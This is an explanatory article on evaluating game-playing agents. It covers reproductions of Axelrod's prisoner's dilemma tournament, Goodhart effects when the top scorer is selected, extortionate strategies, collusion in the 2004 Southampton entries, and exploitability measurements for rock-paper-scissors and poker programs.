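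These replays are better evidence than the two wins alone because they cover a much wider range of mixes. But they use only the programs submitted to Axelrod, and all the entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won before. Axelrod acknowledged that this may have helped Tit for Tat, since other entrants could expect to meet it and design their programs to cooperate with it. Changing the mix of these programs cannot remove any such advantage.

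### Replaying the second tournament 25,000 times

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran programs running again, making only the changes needed for modern computers. They connected the code to the Axelrod software library. The published account omitted one of the five match lengths, but they worked it out from the average length.

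They first ran the tournament 25,000 times with the original entrants. Tit for Tat had the highest average score, 2.878 points a round, and about 63% of the wins. Most of the other wins went to a program by Otto Borufsen that had finished third in 1980. Its share is 31.4% in the paper's table but 35% in the discussion. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it has ways to escape cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent appears to be random or very uncooperative.

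The population was the same in every replay, so the different winners came from random choices inside the programs. Tit for Tat was the best entrant in that field on average, but a single tournament had roughly a one in three chance of putting another program first.

In the reproduction, forty of the 63 programs changed places from the original ranking, mostly by no more than three positions. The runner-up of 1980, a program by Danny Champion, fell to twelfth. Knight and colleagues corrected an error in its surviving code but could not establish whether the error had affected the original result.

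### Adding up to four newcomers

The software library contains 209 strategies that were not in Axelrod's second tournament. Knight and colleagues calculated what would have happened if any combination of one to four of them had entered, which came to about 78.8 million tournaments. To do this, they ran one large tournament with all the strategies and picked out the matches that each smaller tournament needed.

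| Newcomers | Number of fields | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

The paper describes the 84.7% as an increase on Tit for Tat's earlier 63%, but the two figures measure different things. The 63% is a share of single tournaments, each affected by chance. In the newcomer study, each field has one winner, based on scores averaged over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the effect of chance. With no newcomers, this method would make Tit for Tat the winner 100% of the time.

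The rise from 60.8% with three newcomers to 75.4% with four is also hard to explain. Borufsen's program overtakes Tit for Tat when all the library strategies enter, so it does better against them on average, and its share of wins should keep growing as newcomers arrive. Knight and colleagues report the pattern without explaining it, so the exact percentages may be less reliable than the general result.

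Newcomers hardly ever win. This gives little support to Axelrod's claim that Tit for Tat is robust, because even with four newcomers, the original programs make up 94% of the field. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Knight (2025) argues that Tit for Tat's persistence is a sign of weakness, because it means that Axelrod's field suited Tit for Tat particularly well.

A lead that survives a 6% change in the population was large compared with the effect of a few newcomers. Either a strong strategy or a favourable field could produce such a lead, so its persistence alone can't distinguish between them. Larger changes to the population provide more useful evidence.

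### When the original programs become a minority

Knight and colleagues first added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, who were studying strategies that can extort points from opponents. A generous variant of Tit for Tat won in this field of 73, followed by Borufsen's program, another generous variant, and Tit for Tat itself. The original programs still made up 86% of the entrants, and cooperation fell only slightly, from 75% of moves to 73%.

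They then entered all 209 library strategies at once, creating a field of 272 in which the original programs made up 23%. Tit for Tat finished 57th. Borufsen's program did best of the original entrants, finishing 16th. Most of the programs above it were developed by automated training rather than designed by hand.

| Field | Chance of an altered move | Tit for Tat's place | Its place among the 63 original programs |
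|---|---|---|---|
| Original 63 | none | 1st | 1st |
| 73, with Stewart and Plotkin's strategies | none | 4th | 2nd |
| 272, with the whole library | none | 57th | 19th |
| Original 63 | 1% | 28th | 28th |
| 272, with the whole library | 1% | 70th | 28th |
| 272, with the whole library | 5% | 69th | 32nd |

The last column, counted from the rankings in the paper's figures, makes fields of different sizes easier to compare. In the full library field without noise, eighteen programs that had ranked below Tit for Tat in the original tournament finished above it. One of them rose from 47th to 28th. The newcomers' own strength cannot explain this reversal, because the programs that changed order were in both fields.

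Knight and colleagues found that the new leaders cooperate with one another and appear to exploit weaker strategies. Tit for Tat does not exploit anyone. It loses few points this way in a field where most programs cooperate and retaliate, but more in one with many exploitable opponents. Its matches against Random in the first tournament showed the same weakness on a small scale.

The newcomers' success also depended on the population. All fifteen strategies that finished above Borufsen's program in the large field were among the 209 newcomers, but none of the 209 won when they entered the original tournament one at a time. The winner of the large tournament would therefore not have won Axelrod's, just as Tit for Tat, which won Axelrod's, did not win the large one.

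This supports Knight's view that it is a mistake to generalise from Axelrod's field, but it does not make 57th Tit for Tat's true rank. Researchers and volunteers chose which strategies to contribute to the library, and nobody designed it to represent the opponents that a player would meet elsewhere. Tit for Tat also finished in the top quarter of that field, which is respectable for a rule that remembers only one move. Axelrod's evidence that it does fairly well in many populations has held up better than the idea that it is the strongest strategy.

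### Noise with the same entrants

The noisy runs in the table are a separate test, because noise changes the payoff table itself. When the original entrants played with a 1% chance that any move would be altered, Tit for Tat fell from first to 28th, and a program that had finished 47th in 1980 won. Cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%.

Adding 1% noise lowered Tit for Tat's rank among the original programs more than adding 209 new competitors did. With noise, it placed 28th among the originals whether or not the newcomers took part. A tester who saw only its 70th place in the large noisy tournament might blame the new opponents for a drop that noise alone could have caused.

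Knight and colleagues point out that the noisy runs are somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have included error correction if they had known about the noise. A few of their programs coped anyway. The best original program finished fifth in the large field with 1% noise, and the best with 5% noise finished third. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of these programs were too complicated for the cooperative conditions of the original tournament, where their extra mechanisms were of little use.

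The payoff values can also change which strategy wins. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoff tables produced different winners. Nearly all the tournaments that researchers cite in support of Tit for Tat used Axelrod's values of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Traits that win in many fields

Even if no strategy wins everywhere, some traits may help in most populations. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper looked for such traits across many sampled sets of entrants in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2024). Knight and colleagues use the five traits from that study to interpret their own results. These traits differ from Axelrod's advice in several places.

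| Axelrod's advice | Glynatsi, Knight and Harper's advice |
|---|---|
| Never defect first | Never defect first if there is no noise, or if matches are long |
| Retaliate, then forgive | Reciprocate, but retaliate more readily in short matches and be more generous under noise |
| Don't try to outscore the opponent | Be a little envious |
| Keep the strategy simple | Cleverness is acceptable |
| No equivalent | Adapt to the average level of cooperation in the tournament |

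Reciprocity is on both lists, so Axelrod's conclusion about it still holds against a much broader set of opponents, but his advice against envy and cleverness does not. That advice made sense in a field where most of the successful programs were already willing to cooperate and attempts to gain an advantage mainly provoked retaliation.

To follow the advice to adapt, a player has to estimate the population's average level of cooperation. In the noisy version of the original tournament, the winner cooperated in 61% of moves, slightly below the average of 65%, and Tit for Tat cooperated in 70%. In the large field without noise, the average was 63%, but the top sixteen programs cooperated in between 70% and 82% of their moves. So even a trait shared by winners in many fields doesn't give a designer a single level of cooperation to aim for.

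## Choosing, training and copying the winners

So far, the agents have stayed the same while the population around them changed. In practice, people act on a ranking by deploying the top agent, training new agents until they score higher, or making many copies of the winner. Each of these can make the score a poorer guide to how an agent will do in deployment.

### The score as target plus error

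Let p(j) be opponent j's share of the test population and q(j) its share of the deployment population. Then

test score of i = deployment score of i + the sum over all j of (p(j) − q(j)) × A(i,j).

The sum is the proxy's error. The differences p(j) − q(j) add up to zero, so the error is zero for an agent that scores the same against every opponent. The error is large and positive for an agent that does best against opponents that are more common in the test than in deployment.

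In the earlier example, Always Cooperate made up 80% of the test population and Tit for Tat made up 80% of the deployment population. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat both have an error of zero. Always Defect has an error of 0.7 × 50 − 0.7 × 14 = 25.2 points, which is the gap between its scores of 42.4 and 17.2.

An agent can come first because its deployment score is high or because its error is high, so picking the top scorer tends to select for both. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of a lead will survive. Suppose that candidates' results vary by the same amount against every opponent, and that a candidate's result against one opponent is no guide to its result against another. The expected fraction of a lead that survives in deployment is then

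(the sum over all j of p(j) × q(j)) / (the sum over all j of p(j)²).

For the two populations above, this is 0.17 / 0.66, or 26%. A candidate that scores 10 points above average in the test should score only about 2.6 points above average in deployment.

If the test gives its opponents equal weight, as a round robin does, the formula reduces to those opponents' share of the deployment population. If a round robin's entrants make up 60% of the deployment population, 60% of a lead would carry over to deployment on average.

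The winner will keep more of its lead if some agents are good against most opponents, as is often the case. It will keep less, and can even fall behind, if agents that do well against the test opponents tend to do badly against the others.

### When stricter selection backfires

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens when someone selects only the candidates with the highest proxy scores and keeps raising the cutoff. In the paper's main model, the proxy is the target plus an error independent of the target, and the result depends on how common extreme errors are.

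| Distribution of the target | Distribution of the error | Effect of a stricter cut |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation between proxy and target among the selected candidates falls towards zero, but very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The average target rises and then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The average target rises, then falls back to what it was with no selection |
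| Power law | Power law | The proxy stays excellent if extreme targets are more common than extreme errors, and can become harmful if they are much rarer |

Under a power law, very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. A candidate with a low target value needs a larger error to make the cut, and power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. So among the candidates that make the cut, those with low target values often have the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, to distinguish it from the weak form, in which further selection is useless but not harmful.

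When errors follow a power law, selecting the top candidates by a proxy can be risky even if the proxy correlates highly with the target across all candidates. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.9 makes it risky to keep fewer than about half the candidates, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

One of their simulations closely resembles a change of opponent. An algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds and adjusts after each response, while the user's tastes drift towards what the algorithm has already shown. The simulated user's tastes drift less in the test than in deployment. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test and deployment scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best in the test scored 61,099 there but only 986 in deployment, where the best version scored 56,539.

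Tournament scores are bounded, so their errors cannot follow a power law indefinitely, but a few candidates with very large errors are enough to cause the same reversal. Suppose a developer tests 98 copies of Tit for Tat and two of Always Defect in the population that is mostly Always Cooperate, then deploys some of them in one that is mostly Tit for Tat. Candidates chosen at random would average 27.7 points in deployment. The top fifty from the test would average 27.5 because they include both copies of Always Defect, and the top two, which are those copies, would average 17.2.

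In this example, the error is also not independent of the target, since the candidates with the largest error do worst in deployment. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. If the target and error are jointly normal with mean zero, and the developer keeps only candidates that score above a high threshold m, the average target of those candidates is approximately

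m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c, the covariance between target and test score, is positive. In this case, which they call benign, stricter selection keeps raising the average target even though the correlation among the selected candidates goes to zero. In a tournament, however, a + c can be negative. Among the three strategies in the example, the variance of the errors is about six times that of the deployment scores, and a + c is about −34. With values like these, stricter selection would lower the average deployment score even if every distribution were normal.

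Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which power-law errors tend to be larger when the target is low. The average target then falls to its minimum as the cut gets stricter. When errors are independent of the target, a similarly light-tailed target with heavy-tailed errors produces only the weak form. An agent that earns its score by exploiting particular opponents may well have both a large error and a low target, so results that assume independence can be too optimistic.

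### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The error formula measures the gap between test and deployment but does not explain its cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes, which often occur together. Some of these causes fit multi-agent evaluation better than others.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In multi-agent evaluation, the equivalent is picking a tournament winner whose opponents happened to suit it. This fits the general definition, but not Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the difference is normally distributed noise. In a tournament, the difference is the same for two agents that play identically, and a tester who knew both populations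 could calculate it exactly. *Embedded Agency* suggests Bayesian reasoning as a remedy, which here would mean expecting the winner to keep only part of its lead in the new population, as in the 26% calculation.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the target breaks down. Among ordinary agents, a higher tournament score might mostly reflect general skill, while the very highest scores might come from agents that had learned the weaknesses of particular opponents. This example fits the definition only loosely, because the payoff table and the error formula apply to the top-scoring agents just as they do to the others, and only the relationship between score and general skill across candidates changes.

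Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a closer multi-agent case called accidental steering. Several agents push the same quantity upwards. No agent can reach a certain threshold alone, but together they exceed it, and above it a higher proxy value means a worse result. A tester who added one new agent at a time to a fixed population could miss this.

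In causal failure, acting on the proxy changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Copying a tournament winner fits this closely, because the winner earned its score in a population with few copies of itself, and every new copy changes that population.

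In adversarial failure, another agent with its own goals exploits the way people use the proxy. For example, a team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs in 2004 to raise the score of one of them. The entrants who set out to exploit forgiving programs in Axelrod's second tournament are a much weaker example, because they were trying to win, not to corrupt the ranking.

### Training against a library of opponents

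Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies to win tournaments against opponents from the Axelrod software library. They used several designs, including lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines, which switch between a fixed number of internal states and choose a move in each. The best lookup table had 64 entries and based each move on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two.

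They trained most of these strategies with an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with 40 versions of a strategy.
2. Play each version against the training opponents many times and calculate its average score.
3. Keep the best ten, and create new versions by combining and randomly altering existing ones.
4. Repeat for up to 500 generations.

Harper and colleagues then entered the trained strategies in a tournament with 176 entrants and 200 rounds per match, and ran the tournament 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first eleven places. The lookup table came first with an average of 2.955 points a round, and DBS, the best strategy designed by a person, averaged 2.857.

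The result shows that automated training can produce strategies that outscore human-designed ones against a known set of opponents. It is much weaker evidence about unknown opponents, because many of the tournament opponents were also in the training set. Harper and colleagues note that the best parameters depend on the pool of opponents. There was some transfer, however, since they had trained most of the strategies on an earlier version of the library, without DBS and several other opponents, and the trained strategies still came out on top.

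The transfer had limits, since even the trained strategies failed to win when added one at a time to the field of Axelrod's second tournament. A cleaner experiment would train strategies on half of the library and test them on the other half.

Harper and colleagues also compared training with and without noise, which changes the game but not the population. The table shows the average points per round for two designs, each trained both ways.

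| Strategy | Tournament without noise | Tournament with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16-state machine, trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine, trained with 5% noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Five-node neural network, trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Five-node neural network, trained with 5% noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |

Training with noise lowered the 16-state machine's score by 0.03 points a round in the tournament without noise and raised it by 0.14 in the noisy one. The lookup table that won the tournament without noise finished outside the top fifteen in the noisy one, which was won by DBS, a strategy designed to handle noise. The training conditions that gave the highest score in one tournament were therefore a poor choice for the other, while slightly less specialised training did well in both.

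Glynatsi and colleagues likewise found no strategy among 195 that performs well across diverse conditions.

### Agents that learn together

Harper and colleagues trained their agents against fixed opponents. When several agents learn at the same time instead, each can adapt to habits that the others happened to develop during that training run.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a test for this called joint-policy correlation. (A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions.) The tester repeats the same training several times with different random seeds, then pairs the first player from each run with the second player from every run. If D is the average score of pairs that trained together and O is the average score of pairs that did not,

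proportional loss = (D − O) / D.

One of the test games was laser tag in a small grid world, where each agent sees only part of its surroundings and scores by hitting the other twice with a beam. With independent learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of the environment, the loss with separately trained partners was 34.2% on one map. Those partners had trained with the same algorithm on the same game and map, so the loss came only from differences between training runs.

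Lanctot and colleagues proposed to reduce the loss by training against a mix of policies:

1. Start with a random policy for each player.
2. Play the existing policies against one another and record the results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to choose a mix of policies for each player, giving every policy at least a small share.
4. Train a new policy for each player against the other players' mixes, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

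The minimum share in step 3 keeps older or weaker policies in the mix, so the new policy has to cope with them too. A faster, parallel version of this method reduced the loss to 5.5%.

The 5.5% loss still applies only to partners trained by the same method. An agent built another way could play quite differently from any policy in the collection, and the loss could be much larger.

According to Manheim, self-play is especially prone to such problems. If an agent has a mistaken model of the game, its copies share the mistake, and their play can seem to confirm it. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes nobody will try a certain attack will not meet that attack in self-play, so its scores will not reveal the mistake.

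### What happens when a winner spreads

Copying changes the population even if nobody alters the agents. Suppose that a share x of a large population plays Always Defect and the rest play Always Cooperate. In a ten-round match,

- Always Defect averages 50 − 40x.
- Always Cooperate averages 30 − 30x.

Always Defect scores higher at every value of x, so people who copy the higher scorer will keep switching to it. It averages 46 points when 10% of the population plays it but only 10 when everyone does, which is less than the 30 everyone earned before anyone played it.

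Tit for Tat does better among its own copies, but other strategies can still displace it indirectly. In a population where everyone plays Tit for Tat, a newcomer playing Always Cooperate earns the same 30 points, so that strategy's share can grow by chance. Once Always Cooperate makes up more than about 44% of the population, a few Always Defect players will outscore everyone else and spread. In the original population, they would have averaged about 14 points and could not have spread.

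*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) argues that this weakness is general. If any strategy can appear, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be destabilised by some sequence of newcomers. The first newcomers may gain no advantage themselves but make it possible for later ones to invade. The result applies to games without a known last round. In a match of exactly ten rounds, a strategy that copies Tit for Tat but defects in round ten can invade Tit for Tat directly.

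Some strategies may still last much longer than others. But a winner may look stable in a simulation because the researchers restricted the set of strategies and left out newcomers that would have displaced it.

### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies that depend only on the previous round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player can use one to force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does. These are called zero-determinant strategies because the determinant of a matrix is zero in one step of the proof.

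An extortionate strategy uses this control to claim a larger share of the gains from cooperation. With the usual payoffs, mutual defection gives 1 point a round. The strategy in the table below ensures that its average gain above 1 point is three times its opponent's:

(own average − 1) = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

| Previous round | Own points | Opponent's points | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | (own − 1) − 3 × (opponent's − 1) |
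|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0 | 5 | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "change in cooperation" column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if it cooperated in the previous round. Over a long match, these changes must average zero, because a player's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column is always 26 times the change, so it must average zero too, which gives the equation above whatever strategy the opponent uses.

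Against Always Cooperate, this strategy averages 3.73 points a round and its opponent averages 1.91. An opponent that cooperates more raises its own score, but it raises the extortioner's score by three times as much.

Two copies of the strategy can't both gain three times as much as the other. Both equations hold only if each copy averages exactly 1 point, the same as if they always defected. The strategy also averages 1 point against Tit for Tat in the long run, because Tit for Tat keeps the two averages equal.

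These figures show how far extortion could spread among unconditional cooperators. If y is the share of cooperators and everyone else plays the extortionate strategy,

- the extortioner averages 3.73y + 1 × (1 − y).
- the cooperator averages 3y + 1.91 × (1 − y).

The extortioner outscores cooperators only while cooperators make up more than 56% of the population. Copying the winner would therefore spread extortion to only about 44% of the population. Everyone would then average 2.5 points, instead of the 3 they would earn if all cooperated.

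*The Art of War* summarises two early responses to Press and Dyson. Some zero-determinant strategies did very well in Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament. The winner was a generous strategy, which accepts a smaller gain than its opponent to keep cooperation going. In 2013, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution, though they can succeed if players can recognise their opponents and treat copies of themselves differently.

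Extortionate strategies do much better when a tournament ranks players by wins instead of average points. In Harper and colleagues' tournament without noise, ZD-Extort-4 outscored its opponent in about 151 of 175 matches but did not reach the top fifteen by average points. So a tournament could favour extortion through its scoring rule, its population or both.

Some populations do reward extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People learned to cooperate with these programs and, unlike the agents in an evolutionary model, could not switch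 to extortion themselves.

### Winning tournaments and taking over populations

*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) compares the strategies that score well in tournaments with those that take over populations. The study tested all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies using a model called the Moran process. At each step, every member of a small population plays all the others. The model then copies one member, chosen with a probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces a member chosen at random. This repeats until only one strategy is left.

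If i members of a population of N play a certain strategy, its average score is

(a × (i − 1) + b × (N − i)) / (N − 1),

where a is its score against a copy of itself and b is its score against the other strategy. A single invader meets no copies, so only b counts. In a population of fourteen with one outsider, each of the other thirteen plays twelve of its thirteen matches against copies, and a matters far more.

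A population of two can be very misleading because neither strategy ever meets a copy of itself. The table ranks strategies by how well they invade a population when they start with one member. A rank of 1 is best.

| Strategy | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 7 | N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 2 | 43 | 87 | 101 |
| ZD-Extort-4 | 16 | 81 | 136 | 145 |
| 16-state machine trained for tournaments | 31 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

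Strategies trained to win tournaments were the best at invading larger populations. In a population of fourteen, a single copy of the 16-state machine took over 21% of the time on average, compared with 7% for a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage. A round robin with one copy of each entrant is a reasonable guide to how well a strategy invades, since a lone invader also plays nearly all its early matches against other strategies.

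The same tournament-trained strategies were less good at keeping out invaders. Collective Strategy, which a person designed for evolutionary contests, was the best at keeping them out. It cooperates in round one and defects in round two. After that, it cooperates only with opponents that opened with the same two moves and have not defected since. When it held thirteen of the fourteen places, it kept control 99.8% of the time, compared with 93% for a neutral strategy.

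Knight, Harper and colleagues also trained three strategies to take over populations in which they started with half of the places. Two of them developed signals for recognising their own copies without being instructed to. One cooperates twice, defects once, and then goes back to cooperating if its opponent has made the same moves. In populations of fourteen, it ranked second at resisting invasion but only 46th at invading. The early defection helps it recognise its copies but provokes other strategies, which matters most when copies are rare.

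A developer who trains an agent to score well against others may therefore get a strategy that spreads easily but is easier to displace once it is common. Training it in a population that already contains many copies can produce a strategy that spreads less easily but is harder to displace. These results are averages over the library's strategies, so they also depend on which strategies the library contains. The study considered only two strategies at a time and did not test how noise would affect the recognition signals.

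### The Southampton entries

Programs that recognise one another can also manipulate a tournament. The 2004 tournament with 223 programs marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, and its organisers allowed teams to submit several programs. The team from Southampton submitted 60.

Southampton's programs used their first five to ten moves as a signal. When two of them recognised each other, one always defected and the other always cooperated, so the first received 5 points a round and the second received nothing. If an opponent didn't give the signal, the Southampton program defected continuously to keep the opponent's score down. Southampton's programs took the first three places and many of the places near the bottom. The competition judged each team by its highest-scoring program, so the low scores didn't affect the team's result.

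Ignoring the opening signals, the team's leading program gets 5 points a round from each helper, while a rival that responds to the helpers' constant defection by defecting gets about 1. If helpers make up a quarter of the field, this gives the leader an advantage of roughly 0.25 × 4 = 1 point a round in the overall averages. The leader could then score up to about 1.3 points a round less than its rival against the rest of the field and still finish ahead.

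In the error formula, the helpers make up a large share of the test population and none of a deployment population that excludes the team. The leading program's score is accurate for the tournament, and more matches against the same entrants would only confirm it. The team entered the helpers to change the ranking, whereas the kingmakers in Axelrod's first tournament affected the result by accident.

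## Searching for the opponent that beats a winner

A tournament tests an agent only against the opponents that happen to enter. A tester can also search for the opponent that beats the agent by the most. The result doesn't depend on who entered, so it is a useful check on a tournament score, though it measures the agent's worst case rather than its performance against the entrants.

### Exploitability and average score

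Exploitability is how much an agent loses, compared with equilibrium play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. For a two-player zero-sum game, *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker agents that adapt to their opponents, uses the standard formula:

exploitability of i = the best score any opponent can get against i − the score that opponent would get in equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and both players average zero. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time and the other moves 25% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose 0.25, so paper is the best reply and the player's exploitability is the 0.25 points a round that paper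 gains.

Ranking players by average score can put them in the opposite order. The table shows three players in a population where 60% always play scissors, 20% always play rock and 20% always play paper.

| Player | Average score per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.40 | 1 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

An agent's exploitability limits how badly it can do in a new population. No opponent can beat the second player by more than 0.25 a round, so that player cannot average less than −0.25 in any population. This guarantee covers even opponents that nobody has thought of, unlike calculations from a payoff table, which cover only the agents in the table.

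### Why a search gives only a lower bound

To calculate exploitability exactly, a tester must find the best reply among all possible strategies. This is feasible in small games. *StratFormer*, for example, uses Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and 936 distinct decision situations. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also solves for exact best replies, because scoring agents against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks.

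This isn't feasible in larger games. Go has about 10^172 possible states, and the two-player poker game used in the main annual competition for poker programs has more than 10^160 decision points. Testers have to search for a strong opponent instead, either with a hand-written procedure or by training a new agent against a fixed copy of the one they are testing.

The best possible opponent wins at least as much as any opponent a search finds, so the winnings of the opponent found are a lower bound on exploitability. Finding an opponent that wins proves that the agent has a weakness, but a poor search can miss a weakness that exists. For example, if a tester had tried only rock and scissors against the half-rock player above, that player would have looked unbeatable.

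The same problem affects comparisons over time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a test of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained to beat an early version of Solly won an average of about 1 unit a round, while those trained against later versions won about 0.25. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but its remaining weaknesses may also have become harder for that training method to find.

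### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured both quantities for the same 43 programs, which came from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Contestants wrote 25 of them. The other 18 were "seed" programs, many of them deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and another that plays a sequence based on the digits of pi.

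A match lasts 1,000 rounds, so scores run from −1,000 to 1,000. A program's population return is its average score per match against an opponent drawn at random from the 43 programs. Its within-population exploitability is its average loss to whichever of the 43 does best against it. The table lists the ten programs with the highest return after subtracting exploitability.

| Program | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
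|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Mod1bot | 203 | 90 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
| Robertot | 178 | 50 |
| Boom | 169 | 28 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |
| Sweetrock | 146 | 41 |
| Piedra | 146 | 41 |

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder, which each won one of the competitions, lead on both measures. The other eight programs rank very differently on the two. Phasenbott has the third-highest return in the table but is the most exploitable, while Shofar has only the eighth-highest return but is the third least exploitable. Part of this pattern comes from how programs were selected for the table, since a program with a modest return could only make the top ten if its exploitability was low. The table shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do across all 43 programs.

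The least exploitable of the 43 programs is the one that plays at random, so ranking by exploitability alone would put it first, even though it averages zero against every opponent.

Testing programs only against others in the population also underestimates their worst losses. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each program, and the largest loss any of them inflicted averaged 420 points, compared with 316 when the opponents were only the other tournament programs. Even 420 is a lower bound, because the test may not include a program's worst opponent. For example, a program that plays a fixed sequence would lose all 1,000 rounds to an opponent that knew the sequence, but a tester would see this only by including such an opponent.

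The benchmark also provides a held-out test, which the trained prisoner's dilemma strategies lacked. A learning agent that trained against all 43 programs reached a return of about 220. When the researchers trained it against 33 programs and tested it against the other ten, it averaged between 120 and 130 across 50 different splits. A little over half of its advantage carried over to the held-out opponents, even though they came from the same two competitions as the training programs.

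### Poker programs that lost more than by folding

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, searched for weaknesses in programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The game was two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets. Their search procedure, local best response, works as follows:

1. Start by treating every pair of private cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
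2. After each of the program's actions, look up how often it would take that action with each pair, and update the probabilities.
3. On the searcher's turn, estimate the value of folding, calling and several bet sizes, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate.

This opponent looks only one action ahead, so a perfect opponent could win more. The table gives its largest measured winnings in big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.)

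| Program | Competition result | Loss per hand to local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 | 1st in 2016 | not tested |
| Slumbot | 2nd in 2016, losing 0.012 per hand to the winner | 4.0 |
| Act1 | 3rd in 2016, losing 0.017 per hand to the other two | 3.3 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | earlier entry | 4.8 |
| Hyperborean 2013 | earlier entry | 5.1 |

A program that folded every hand would lose 0.75 big blinds per hand. Every program tested lost more than four times as much. By comparison, margins of less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had decided the matches between the top three programs in the 2016 competition. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the programs' shared weakness to treating groups of similar hands as if they were the same.

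Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition but lost less than Slumbot did to local best response. This suggests, but does not prove, that the two measures rank the agents differently, because a better search might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot. The competition winner's developers could not take part before the deadline, so the agent's rank by local best response is unknown. Lisý and Bowling expected the winner to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit a storage limit.

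The lower bound also depends heavily on the search settings. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, local best response won only 0.8 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, because it bet too early. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 3.8. Against another program, which distinguished every hand but was designed around only a few bet sizes, local best response lost 0.5 per hand when limited to those sizes and won 2.4 when it could use all 56.

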